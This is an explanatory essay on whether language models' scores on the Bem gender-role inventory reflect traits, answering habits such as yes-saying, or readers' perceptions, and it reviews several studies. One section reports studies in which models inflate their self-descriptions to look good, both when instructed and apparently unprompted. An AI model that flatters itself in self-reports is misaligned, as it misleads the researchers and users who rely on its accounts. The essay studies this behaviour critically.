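Researchers would have to ask these questions in one conversation and observe the behaviour in another, because the question about keeping a correct answer could itself make the model less likely to change its answers. The results would describe sycophancy, caution and tact. Combining them into masculinity and femininity scores would lose the detail that made the questions useful.

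## The view that the scores come from answering habits

A model's self-ratings could predict its behaviour poorly because they have little to do with traits. Suppose a model tends to pick high numbers on any questionnaire. It will rate itself high on "assertive" and "compassionate", but also on "conceited", and a researcher who looks only at the first two will conclude that it has both qualities. Psychologists call this response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item. It is called yes-saying when the answers are high and no-saying when they are low.

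The worry that answering habits affect the scores is older than language models. Ray and Lovejoy (1984), in *The Great Androgyny Myth*, raised it about an Australian inventory of the same type as Bem's, because its masculinity scale had no anti-masculine items. They replaced 45 of its 80 items with their opposites and posted the result to voters in New South Wales, 214 of whom sent back usable answers. They planned to build balanced scales, with half the items scored in each direction. Only 36 items distinguished men from women, though, and the balanced scales made from these had alphas of just .40 and .30. They went back to scales with all items scored in the same direction and measured yes-saying separately, by adding up how often people agreed with the items of another, balanced questionnaire. Yes-saying correlated at .14 with masculinity and .44 with femininity, but correcting for it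 barely changed how the two scales related to neuroticism and self-esteem.

So yes-saying was a nuisance in that sample, but a fairly small one. In language models response bias seems to be much larger.

### Telling a trait from a habit

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, start from an equation for a single answer:

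$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is respondent *i*'s rating on item *j*, $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level of the trait, $b_i$ is their response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 if agreeing with the item raises the score (forward-keyed) and −1 if agreeing lowers it (reverse-keyed). On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

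Take a respondent whose neuroticism is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and whose bias is +0.5. Leaving out the noise, they rate forward-keyed items 4.5 and reverse-keyed items 2.5. The trait pushes the two ratings apart, while the bias lifts both. With the average forward-keyed rating $\bar{R}_f$ and the average reverse-keyed rating $\bar{R}_r$, a researcher can recover each part:

$$\hat{\theta} = m + \frac{\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r}{2}, \qquad \hat{b} = \frac{\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r}{2} - m$$

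These give 4 and 0.5, as they should. With only forward-keyed items, the researcher would see just the 4.5, which could equally come from a very neurotic respondent with no bias or a mildly neurotic one (3.5) with a bias of one point.

The same idea works for a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who rate the forward-keyed items high will rate the reverse-keyed ones low, and the two averages will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. Assuming that trait and bias are independent, the share of the variation that comes from bias is

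$$\pi_b = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $\bar{R}_f$ and $\bar{R}_r$ across respondents.

### 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 assistant models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with roughly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Ten were proprietary systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, and the other 46 were open. They presented each item in a new conversation, at temperature 0, and compared the models' answers with archived answers from 20,993 people.

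For neuroticism, the correlation between the two averages was −.82 in people and +.68 in models. The formula gives bias shares of 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the variation between people and 81 to 90% of the variation between models.

Five of the models had given the same number to all 300 items, which is pure response bias. Without them, the correlations were still between +.55 and +.74, so bias still accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation.

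These percentages describe only differences between models. If all 56 had the same level of a trait, the trait would contribute nothing to the variation, even if it were real. This is plausible, since Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models largely agree in the advice they give. But Meyer and colleagues also estimated the trait levels themselves and found most of them near the midpoint of the scale, so any personality the models shared was bland by this measure.

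### Reliable scores and movable profiles

A questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items can make biased answers look like good measurement. If one model rates everything a point higher than another, that difference makes the items of a scale correlate across models, which raises measures of consistency such as Cronbach's alpha.

Meyer and colleagues compared 29 instruments, made up of the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk-taking. Some of the risk-taking measures were questionnaires and others were tasks, such as choosing between gambles. The larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models' answers were, with a correlation of −.95 across the instruments. Alpha ran from .85 to .96 on instruments with few or no such items. On balanced instruments the items hardly correlated, and alpha fell as low as −.52. In people the corresponding correlation was −.41, and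 balanced instruments stayed reasonably consistent.

The pattern held under ten ways of asking the questions, including some in which the model could see its earlier answers. Difficulty with negation did not explain the pattern either. When the researchers left out the reverse-keyed Big Five items that contain a negation, the correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages hardly changed.

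A model's profile also depends on which items a researcher picks. Suppose a model has a neuroticism of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of +0.5, so it rates every item 3.5. Its neuroticism score is 3.5 on forward-keyed items alone and 2.5 on reverse-keyed items alone, after reversal. The same model therefore appears slightly anxious or slightly calm, and the gap between the two scores is always twice the bias. Meyer and colleagues drew both profiles for every model on the 14 instruments that allowed it. The two profiles nearly matched for the average person but were far apart for many models.

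### What a uniform bias does to Bem's scores

Meyer and colleagues did not test the Bem inventory. What follows is a derivation from their equation and not one of their results.

All 40 scored traits on Bem's form are forward-keyed, so every $k_j$ equals +1 and the midpoint drops out of the equation. If the respondent's bias is the same on both lists, the two scores and the difference score are, apart from noise,

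$$M = \theta_M + b, \qquad F = \theta_F + b, \qquad D = F - M = \theta_F - \theta_M$$

A uniform bias raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, so it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was most stable within a single questionnaire, which gives some support to the assumption that the bias is uniform.

The four-way classification lacks this protection. For a respondent whose true level is 4.5 on both scales, the table applies three sets of cut-offs from earlier: the midpoint of 4, the medians from the Italian study (4.40 and 4.65) and the medians that Reilly and colleagues found in Australia (4.60 and 5.30).

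| Bias | Masculinity score | Femininity score | Difference score | Midpoint | Italian medians | Australian medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | undifferentiated | undifferentiated | undifferentiated |
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | androgynous | masculine | undifferentiated |
| +1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | androgynous | androgynous | androgynous |

All three rules agree when answers are biased by one point, but an upward bias and a downward bias lead them to opposite labels for identical traits. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the label is right. The five models that gave the same number throughout are the extreme case. If they had done this on Bem's form, each would have had a difference score of zero, which counts as androgynous by that measure. The midpoint rule would label a model undifferentiated if it always chose 2 and androgynous if it always chose 6.

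The equations also imply that if models differ mainly in bias, those with high masculinity scores should have high femininity scores too. Among Bem's students the two scores were almost unrelated, but across the five models that Huang and colleagues tested, the average scores correlate at about .99. This is weak evidence for bias, because there are only five models and one of them, GPT-4, scored well below the rest on both scales and accounts for much of the correlation. A uniform bias also can't fully explain GPT-4's scores, which were 1.7 points lower than GPT-3.5-turbo's on masculinity but only 0.9 lower on femininity.

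### Where the cancellation fails

Subtracting the masculinity score from the femininity score removes a bias only if the bias moves every rating equally, and the ends of the scale prevent this. A rating of 1 can't go any lower. Suppose a model's unbiased rating is 1 for four feminine traits, such as "gullible" and "childlike", and at least 2 for all the others. A downward bias of one point then lowers the masculinity score by 1 but the femininity score by only 0.8. The difference score therefore rises by 0.2, which makes the model look slightly more feminine even though its traits haven't changed.

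Bias can also vary from item to item. If its average is $\bar{b}_M$ on the masculine traits and $\bar{b}_F$ on the feminine ones, the difference score becomes

$$D = \theta_F - \theta_M + (\bar{b}_F - \bar{b}_M)$$

Among Ray and Lovejoy's respondents, yes-saying was more closely related to femininity scores than to masculinity scores. A model's ratings might drift upwards over a long list. Bem's printed order alternates the kinds of trait, which would spread the drift over both scales. PsyToolkit's version groups the traits by scale, so the last scale would get most of the increase.

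Some models may instead shift their ratings towards the middle of the scale. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the equation leaves out this habit. If a model halves the distance between each rating and 4, its difference score also halves. A score of −1.2 would then become −0.6, which moves the model from masculine to near masculine in the bands that Barua and colleagues used.

Bem's *t*-ratio is also sensitive to how much the ratings vary within each list, because it divides the difference by a measure of that variation. A strong upward bias pushes many ratings toward 7, which reduces the variation and inflates *t*. With a difference score of 0.3 and standard deviations of 1.4 on both lists, *t* is 0.68 and the respondent is classed as androgynous. If the standard deviations are 0.6, the same difference gives a *t* of 1.58, which is classed as near feminine. If a model gives every item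 the same rating, the calculation is zero divided by zero. The plain difference score avoids this problem.

### Flattering answers

Socially desirable responding is a different habit, because it depends on what the item says. A model that gives whichever answers make it look calm will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", as a calm model would. Meyer and colleagues point out that their method therefore counts this habit as trait. Their bias figures of 81 to 90% exclude it, so some of the remainder may be socially desirable responding.

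Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how readily models can flatter themselves. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. It answered a 60-statement questionnaire once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. The measure of distortion for each trait was the average shift between the two, divided by the standard deviation of the shifts:

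$$d_z = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{SD_\Delta}$$

Nine models and five traits make 45 comparisons. On ordinary rating scales, all 45 showed a significant shift towards the more admirable answer.

Okada and colleagues then presented the same statements in 30 pairs and had the model indicate, on a scale from 1 to 7, which statement in each pair described the person better. They matched the paired statements for desirability, so neither choice was more flattering. For example, they paired "Have a sharp tongue" with "Retreat from others". Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The pairs were somewhat worse at recovering the profiles the researchers had assigned, though most models still did acceptably. Part of that loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

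To match the statements for desirability, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each one. On a sample of 100 English trait words, these models' ratings correlated at .95 with people's ratings. Models can therefore judge accurately which of Bem's traits sound good. But the researchers told the models to fake their answers, so the experiment shows what they can do when instructed, not how much they fake unprompted.

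There is some evidence that the five models that took the Bem inventory flatter themselves unprompted. Huang and colleagues also gave them the Lying scale, which is meant to detect such flattery. The models' average scores ranged from 9.6 to 18.0 out of 21, with GPT-4 the highest, compared with about 7 for people. The scale is a doubtful measure for a chatbot, though, because a program with few habits of any kind might truthfully say that all of them are good.

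A model that flatters itself should score higher on both of Bem's scales, because most of the masculine and feminine traits are compliments. Yet GPT-4 had the highest Lying score of the five and the lowest score on both scales. Perhaps an assistant makes a good impression partly by being modest, and a model that presents itself as humble may be less likely to claim a "strong personality". Barua and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored between 4.30 and 4.69 out of 5 on a scale of honesty and humility, well above the usual human average.

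Avoiding unflattering traits could lower a model's femininity score more than its masculinity score, because "gullible" and "childlike" are feminine items, while "aggressive" is masculine. Suppose a model would otherwise rate itself 4 on all three but answers 1 to avoid looking bad. Its femininity score falls by 0.30 and its masculinity score by 0.15, so its difference score falls by 0.15. That is about the size of the masculine lean reported for GPT-4 at temperature 1 (−0.16) and for GPT-3.5-turbo (−0.2).

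The tilt could also go the other way. "Dominant" and "forceful" are unattractive qualities in a chatbot, and a model that also rated those two 1 instead of 4 would lose 0.45 on masculinity and 0.30 on femininity, so its difference score would rise by 0.15. The published averages can't show which happened, but ratings of the individual traits could.

Pairing Bem's traits by desirability, as Okada and colleagues did with the Big Five statements, would remove most of the effect of these answering habits. A researcher might ask whether "self-reliant" or "compassionate" describes the model better, then ask the same about "aggressive" and "gullible". But choices between masculine and feminine traits mainly show the balance between the two. A model high in both would answer much like a model low in both, so the test would be close to the single scale that Bem set out to replace.

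### The neutral traits as a check

Bem's form already contains the means to detect both habits, in its ten desirable and ten undesirable neutral traits. As measures of how good a respondent claims to be, the desirable traits are forward-keyed and the undesirable ones reverse-keyed. Write *P* for the average rating of the desirable ten and *U* for the average rating of the undesirable ten. Applied to these traits, the formulas from Meyer and colleagues become

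$$\hat{b} = \frac{P + U}{2} - 4, \qquad S = 4 + \frac{P - U}{2}$$

The first quantity is an estimate of response bias, which Bem's scoring does not include. The second, *S*, is the social desirability score she defined in 1974. Among students at Stanford, men averaged 4.91 on it and women 5.08.

Two hypothetical models both score 5.6 on masculinity and femininity. The first rates the desirable traits 6.5 and the undesirable traits 1.5. Its estimated bias is 0 and its social desirability score is 6.5, far above the students' average, so yes-saying can't explain its high scores but flattery might. The second rates the desirable traits 6.5 and the undesirable traits 4.5. Its social desirability score is an ordinary 5.0, but its estimated bias is 1.5. Subtracting that bias leaves 4.1 on both scales, and the model would no longer be androgynous by any of the medians used above.

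The estimate is rough because it assumes that an unbiased respondent rejects the undesirable traits about as firmly as it accepts the desirable ones, which may not be true. A high *S* might also be accurate, because developers train assistants to be helpful and truthful. Comparisons between models would be more reliable than the figure for any single model. If the average of the masculinity and femininity scores rose point for point with $\hat{b}$ from one model to the next, response bias would be the obvious explanation.

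Neither study that gave models the full inventory reported a score for the neutral traits. Barua and colleagues call them "distractor items", and Huang and colleagues list only the masculine and feminine scales. Both groups must have collected ratings for the neutral traits, since the models answered the whole form.

As another remedy, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale for half of the items, so that 7 means "always true" for some traits and "never true" for others. A model that merely tended to choose high numbers would then give contradictory answers. Reversing the scale would be easy and would not require rewriting any of Bem's traits, but nobody has tried it yet.

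### Saying yes, saying no and saying what the item asks

The case for response bias is weaker for more capable models. On the Big Five questionnaire, the proprietary models that Meyer and colleagues tested had about as much bias as the average person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. Averaged over the 14 instruments, their bias was less than half that of the open models (0.23 against 0.48), though the figure for the average person was 0.09. Among open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, bigger ones were slightly less biased, but the relationship was not significant for any trait.

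GPT-4's other scores also suggest that it responded to the content of the items. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, it averaged 4.8 out of 5 on agreeableness and 1.6 on neuroticism. Because the questionnaire mixes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, a model that favored one number regardless of the item would score near 3 on both. Uniform agreement or disagreement therefore doesn't explain these scores, though flattery still could.

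Researchers disagree about whether models lean toward "yes" or "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts. In the neutral version, the models chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". In other versions, they had to say yes or no to one of the labels. In English, the yes/no version produced between 31% and 203% more answers equivalent to the second label. When the question became "Do you disagree that …?", four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had chosen the second label in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models prefer the word "no" whatever it means. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

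The comparison for the "disagree" questions is hard to defend, because saying "no" to them amounts to choosing the first label. A better test pairs the two opposite questions, as Meyer and colleagues pair items. A consistent respondent who says yes to "Do you agree?" says no to "Do you disagree?", so exactly half of the answers should be yes. The table applies this test to Braun's counts for 3,394 English questions.

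| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

By this measure, four of the models lean towards yes and GPT-4o is nearly balanced. Difficulty with the word "disagree" may explain some of the imbalance, but the counts are poor evidence of a general habit of saying no.

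Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models 14,320 questions with definite answers, such as whether someone who will "probably" be at a party "might" be there. Most models favoured one answer regardless of the logic, some yes and others no. The researchers scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was yes or on those whose correct answer was no, whichever was lower, so a model that always said yes would get zero. Only nine of the 29 did better than chance.

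This agrees with Meyer and colleagues, who found some models above the neutral point and others below it. This pattern makes them doubt that training models to please users causes the bias, since such training should make all the models agree too much. On the Bem inventory, yes-saying moves a model towards "androgynous" and no-saying moves it towards "undifferentiated", so a researcher can't correct a published label without knowing which habit that model had.

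### What is left when the bias is removed

Models could still differ in genuine ways underneath their habits. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for such differences with a task that involves no self-description. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how concrete, funny or morally relevant each word is. They rated each word five times at temperature 1, which produced almost 75 million ratings. The analysis splits every rating into parts:

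$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

The overall average is $\mu$. The term $\tau_i$ is the effect of word *i* shared by all the models, and $\beta_j$ is model *j*'s general tendency to rate high or low. The term $\iota_{ij}$ is the effect specific to model *j* on word *i*, beyond those three terms, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the noise in repetition *k*.

On average, the models' own views accounted for 16.9% of the variation, compared with less than 0.04% in simulated data without such views. The views were also coherent, in that a model's peculiarities on one quality were 1.7 to 3.4 times more predictable from its own peculiarities on the other 13 qualities than from those of other models.

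The share was highest, at 34.0%, when the models rated how feminine or masculine a word is. Their ratings evidently differ more on this than on anything else on the list, even with their general leanings removed. But these ratings concern what words mean, and a model could rate masculine words differently from other models without having a masculine character. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict behaviour.

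Their method would suit Bem's 60 traits well. If many models rated themselves on every trait several times, $\beta_j$ would capture each model's general leaning. Each model's difference score would then divide into a part shared by all the models and a part specific to that model. If the average model scored −0.2 and a particular one scored −0.5, only −0.3 would be specific to that model, and the repeated ratings would show whether that difference was more than noise.

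## The view that gender lies in the text and its reader

Perhaps a model has no gender role to report, and gender arises only when people read what it writes. Barua and colleagues came close to this view when they explained why they had tested GPT-4. They reject the idea that language models are sentient and think it is not yet clear what it would mean to ask whether a model has a personality. They therefore describe their tests as assessing the personality a user perceives.

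Their method doesn't fit that description, because they asked no users. People who use GPT-4 read its emails, explanations and jokes, but almost never see it rate itself on "gentle". To find out what users perceive, a researcher has to show people the model's writing and ask them about it. Other researchers have done this for gender, though not with Bem's traits.

### Gender as something people do

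Much of this research draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, best known for *Gender Trouble* (1990). Butler argues that people repeat the ways of talking, dressing and moving that their society expects of a woman or a man, until these habits seem to come from a nature they had from the start. This reverses the common assumption that a woman talks, dresses and moves in feminine ways because she has a feminine nature. In a 1988 essay, Butler wrote that gender is "real only to the extent that it is performed".

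Butler calls this "performativity", a term adapted from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances, such as "I promise", do something as well as describing something. For Butler, "It's a girl!" is another such utterance, because it starts years of people treating the child as a girl. The announcement would achieve little by itself and gets its force from countless other people repeating the same norms. So "performed" does not mean "pretended", and nobody makes up a gender alone.

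The theory suggests that rating oneself on the Bem inventory is itself a small gendered act. A woman who rates herself 2 on "assertive" may be reporting how she behaves and also following a norm about how women should describe themselves. Bem later took a similar view, that a culture creates masculinity and femininity.

Butler's theory is easy to apply to language models because it does not assume that words express an inner gender. A reader can recognise "sweetie" as feminine whether a person or a model wrote it. But Butler was describing what people do with their bodies under social pressure, and a model produces only language.

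### ChatGPT's stories and career advice

In *What ChatGPT Tells Us about Gender*, Gross (2023) argues that ChatGPT contributes to this repetition. The program picks up gender norms from the internet and reproduces them in new text, which people then put into CVs, stories and company documents that others read.

When Gross asked ChatGPT what an economics professor looks like, it mentioned a salt-and-pepper beard. In its story about two children choosing careers, Lily became an artist and Ethan an engineer. It listed independence and assertiveness as typical personality traits for boys, and empathy and nurturing for girls, which is close to the stereotype behind Bem's two scales. When Gross asked which skills a 40-year-old should put on a CV, ChatGPT listed technical skills third for a man and ninth for a woman.

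Gross analyses such replies with three of Austin's terms. A locutionary act is saying something with a certain meaning. An illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as advising or warning. A perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as convincing someone. ChatGPT's reply about the CV has a meaning, works as advice, and may lead a woman to move her programming skills down the page.

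The argument depends on that last step, which Gross did not test. Gross matches ChatGPT's phrases with effects such as "convince" and "enlighten", but did not ask any readers whether the phrases had these effects on them. The examples are illustrations, so they can't show how often ChatGPT writes this way. They also concern how ChatGPT describes people, and a program could describe mothers as nurturing without seeming motherly itself.

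### An audit of 16 models

Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, designed a systematic test based on Butler's argument that language limits which genders people can imagine. They therefore looked beyond stereotypes about jobs and emotions to how models connect gender words with the body. They criticise a well-known 2016 study that removed the link between "woman" and "homemaker" from a model's representation of words but deliberately kept the link between "she" and ovarian cancer. In their view, keeping that link still ties gender to anatomy.

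They call the assumption that gender is binary, unchangeable and physical the "folk understanding". To test language models for it, they took sentence openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and computed the probability each model assigned to seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (a term used by some Indigenous North Americans). The openings covered five typically male characteristics and five typically female ones. The 16 models ranged from a 60-million-parameter version of Google's T5 to a 71-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. All were pre-trained models that had not been further trained to be assistants.

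One measure compares the probability of the same ending after two matched openings:

$$\log P(g \mid s) - \log P(g \mid s')$$

Here $g$ is the ending, $s$ is a female characteristic and $s'$ is its male counterpart. Suppose a model gives "a woman" a probability of 4% after the opening about estrogen and 1% after the one about testosterone. With natural logarithms, the result is 1.39. A positive number means that the female characteristic makes the ending more likely. Because the ending stays the same, the result isn't affected by some endings being more common than others.

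"A man" was usually more probable after male characteristics and "a woman" after female ones, and the pattern was more consistent in larger models. In the two largest, Llama's 71-billion-parameter version and Mistral's Mixtral, the ending that fits the folk understanding was the most probable of the seven for all ten characteristics. No model ranked any of the other five endings first. Some models gave words such as "genderfluid" a lower probability than unrelated nouns like "windscreen". Hafner and colleagues suggest that these models may not have learned that the words refer to people, although a rare word would tend to get a low probability anyway.

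They also combined the results into an index of how strongly a model favours the folk ending over the other six. It rose from 0.42 in the smallest T5 to 3.22 in Mixtral, and its rank correlation with model size was .89. Word frequency may account for part of the index, because five of the six competing endings are much rarer than "a man" and "a woman". The matched comparison avoids this problem and gives a result in the same direction. Larger models also tend to be newer and trained on different data, but within each of the five families the largest model scored higher than the smallest.

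In a separate test with 110 illnesses, the models tended to associate transgender and gender-diverse people with mental illness more than with physical illness.

The audit is good evidence that these models tie gender words closely to bodies, but it is only indirectly relevant to the Bem scores, because the inventory has no items about anatomy. A model that strongly links testosterone with "a man" could still get any score on Bem's scales and write in a voice no reader would call masculine.

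### People who saw ChatGPT as male

When ChatGPT was new, Wong and Kim asked 1,552 people about its gender in five studies (*ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, 2023). Unlike Siri or Alexa, ChatGPT had neither a woman's name nor a default female voice to suggest an answer. The table gives the main results.

| What participants saw | How they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
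| A short video of ChatGPT informing, writing, coding or summarising | Male or female | 75% male |
| A video of ChatGPT explaining Hegel's philosophy | Male, neutral or female | 7% male, 93% neutral, 0% female |
| One sentence saying what ChatGPT is | Gave it a human first name | 81% of the gendered names were male |
| A video of ChatGPT summarising an article | Gave it a human first name | 85% of the gendered names were male |
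| A video of ChatGPT giving emotional support | Eight-point scale from male to female | 31% on the male side |

The most popular name was Chad, which sounds a little like "ChatGPT". Wong and Kim therefore repeated the analysis without names beginning with "Ch", and 78% and 83% of the remaining gendered names were still male.

The perception depended heavily on which answers the question allowed. When "neutral" was an option, nearly everyone chose it, and the lead of "male" over "female" came from about seven people. Forcing a choice can reveal a weak association that people would not otherwise mention, but it also makes the association look stronger than it is.

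The gender people perceived also depended on the task. In the last study, people who watched ChatGPT summarise an article rated it on average 0.37 points to the male side of the midpoint, while those who watched it comfort a user rated it 0.33 points to the female side. Wong and Kim attribute this to people associating men with competence and women with warmth. Bem's instrumental and expressive traits divide in much the same way, so a chatbot seems male when it does an instrumental job and female when it does an expressive one.

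They also mention that ChatGPT may seem male because men wrote most of its training text. This is less convincing as a full explanation because participants in the naming study with the one-sentence description read none of ChatGPT's writing there before naming it. Some had probably used it before, but part of the male impression may have had nothing to do with its writing.

### Conversations at seven levels

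In *A Cracked Mirror*, published in November 2026, Faezeh Fadaei, Jenny Carla Moran and Taha Yasseri tested the writing itself more directly. Each of 1,060 American adults had five three-minute conversations with one model, either GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Of these conversations, 5,264 were usable. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and were not allowed to ask about its gender.

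For each conversation, the software randomly chose a level from 0 ("very masculine") to 6 ("very feminine") and put it in the model's instructions. It also randomly chose commuting, relationships, sports or nothing in particular as the topic. The instructions contained no examples of masculine or feminine writing, so the models had to rely on associations they already had. Afterwards, participants rated their partner on the same seven-point scale and explained their rating.

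| Level in the model's instructions | Average rating by participants | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, very masculine | 1.76 | 1.44 |
| 1, moderately masculine | 1.98 | 1.36 |
| 2, slightly masculine | 2.27 | 1.40 |
| 3, neither masculine nor feminine | 2.73 | 1.30 |
| 4, slightly feminine | 3.52 | 1.34 |
| 5, moderately feminine | 3.88 | 1.45 |
| 6, very feminine | 4.27 | 1.49 |

The averages rose with every level, but they cover only 2.5 of the scale's 6 points. On average, participants rated a model instructed to be "very masculine" as slightly masculine. Disagreement among participants would by itself narrow the range somewhat. Nobody can answer below 0, so any participant who chooses a higher number pulls the average towards the middle. Participants may also have understood "slightly" and "very" differently from the models, and some did not want to judge by stereotypes. The researchers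 could not separate these causes. They also point out that participants who chose a different level from the one in the instructions were not wrong.

The result most relevant to the Bem scores is the average rating of 2.73 at the level "neither masculine nor feminine". This is 0.27 below the midpoint of 3, a gap more than five times the standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The lean toward masculine is small, though, and the median rating was exactly 3. By interpolation, a model would have to be about a third of the way from "neither" to "slightly feminine" before participants rated it neutral on average.

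The researchers suggest that people treat the male as the norm, so writing without feminine signals seems masculine. The other levels give this some support. If participants had read everything as more masculine, perhaps because the 200-character limit kept messages short, the averages at both extremes should also have shifted. But they are almost equally far from the midpoint, at 1.24 below and 1.27 above.

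They warn against treating 2.73 as an unprompted baseline. At that level, the model still had instructions to use language that was neither masculine nor feminine, to sound like a real person in an informal chat, and to avoid polished or structured replies. Assistants usually write quite differently, and the experiment had no condition without a gender instruction.

Topic mattered mainly at the masculine levels, where conversations about sports seemed the most masculine and those about relationships the least. Women gave slightly more masculine ratings than men at the middle levels, although the difference was barely significant at "neither masculine nor feminine" (*p* = .047). The three models also differed somewhat, with GPT-5.5 generally seeming the least masculine under masculine instructions and Mistral Medium 3.5 the most feminine under strongly feminine ones.

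In their explanations, participants mentioned warmth, directness and what their partner knew about. Replies at the feminine levels were longer and used words like "aww" and "sweetie", while replies at the masculine levels were shorter and blunter. One participant rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts. Another considered an interest in football a sign of masculinity, then remembered that she had watched a game herself the day before.

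### Does perceived masculinity support the Bem scores?

Huang and colleagues cited Wong and Kim's result as a consensus that ChatGPT is male, and wrote that it "aligned with our findings" from the Bem inventory. "Consensus" is too strong, because 93% of participants did not report perceiving ChatGPT as male when they could answer "neutral". The alignment is also weak. In Huang and colleagues' study, the difference score for GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, was only −0.2, and GPT-4 leaned feminine.

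Agreement in direction would be weak evidence even with clearer scores, because two unrelated measures that each lean one way or the other will agree about half the time.

A reader's rating of a text and a model's rating of itself are different measurements, and Contreras found almost no relationship between the two for traits such as boldness. The questions also differ, because Bem's respondents rate 40 separate traits, while these participants judged how masculine or male the chatbot seemed overall. Even when people rate themselves, how masculine they say they are is only weakly related to their ratings on most of Bem's masculine traits.

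Wong and Kim and *A Cracked Mirror* also used a single scale from masculine or male to feminine or female, so their ratings can't distinguish an androgynous model from an undifferentiated one. In *A Cracked Mirror*, the midpoint label was "neither masculine nor feminine", which left no suitable answer for a participant who thought "both".

No study found so far has collected both self-ratings and readers' ratings for the same models. A researcher could do so by showing people ordinary replies that many models wrote without gender instructions, and asking them to rate the writer on Bem's 40 traits. These ratings would measure what Barua and colleagues said they were measuring. They would also give each model perceived masculinity and femininity scores, and the researcher could compare them with the model's self-ratings trait by trait.

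### What perceived gender changes for users

Videira and DeAndrea (2026), in *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI*, had people rate the credibility (competence, trustworthiness and goodwill) of assistants that appeared female or male while doing a stereotypically feminine or masculine task. Participants had no general preference for either gender. Assistants that seemed very feminine had the highest credibility on feminine tasks and the lowest on masculine ones, whereas the task did not affect the credibility of assistants that seemed masculine. An assistant that people see as feminine may therefore lose credibility when it moves from comforting users to a stereotypically masculine job.

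Gender labels can also affect how fairly people treat an AI. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) cites research in which people were more likely to exploit AI agents labelled female than their human counterparts. In both cases, the researchers gave the AI a gendered appearance or label. The effects may be weaker for a text-only assistant whose gender people must infer from its style.

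### A question about the model or about its audience?

One objection to this approach is that it changes the subject from the model to its readers. "GPT-4 is slightly masculine" is a claim about GPT-4, whereas an average rating of 2.73 describes how American adults judged some short chats in October 2026. If their ideas about men and women changed, the rating would change too, even if the models stayed the same. Wong and Kim's naming study strengthens the objection, because people gave ChatGPT a male name without reading any of its output.

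Defenders can reply that many properties depend on an audience and are still informative about the object. Whether a joke is funny depends on who hears it, but some jokes get more laughs than others from the same crowd. *A Cracked Mirror* allows a similar comparison because it assigned the levels at random, so comparable people rated every level. The differences between the averages must therefore come from the instructions and what the models wrote under them.

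The published averages and standard deviations make it possible to estimate how much of the variation in ratings the assigned level explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{between}}}{SS_{\text{between}} + SS_{\text{within}}} \approx \frac{4{,}400}{14{,}700} \approx .30$$

$SS_{\text{between}}$ is the variation between the seven averages, weighted by the number of conversations, and $SS_{\text{within}}$ is the variation around them. The level accounts for about 30% of the total variation. The other 70% comes from the topics, the models, the course of each conversation and the participants.

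Stable differences between participants may be only a small part of what readers contribute to a text's perceived gender. In a pilot study with 53 people and one model, these differences accounted for about 1% of the variation. Few people seem to see masculinity or femininity in every text. Readers may contribute mostly through shared stereotypes, which would make a text's perceived gender fairly predictable within one culture.

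For a company that wants to know how users will treat its assistant, the audience is the right thing to study anyway. But the reply does not justify the original claim about GPT-4, because that claim specifies no readers, task or instructions. A defensible version would be something like "American adults find this model's informal chat about sports slightly masculine."

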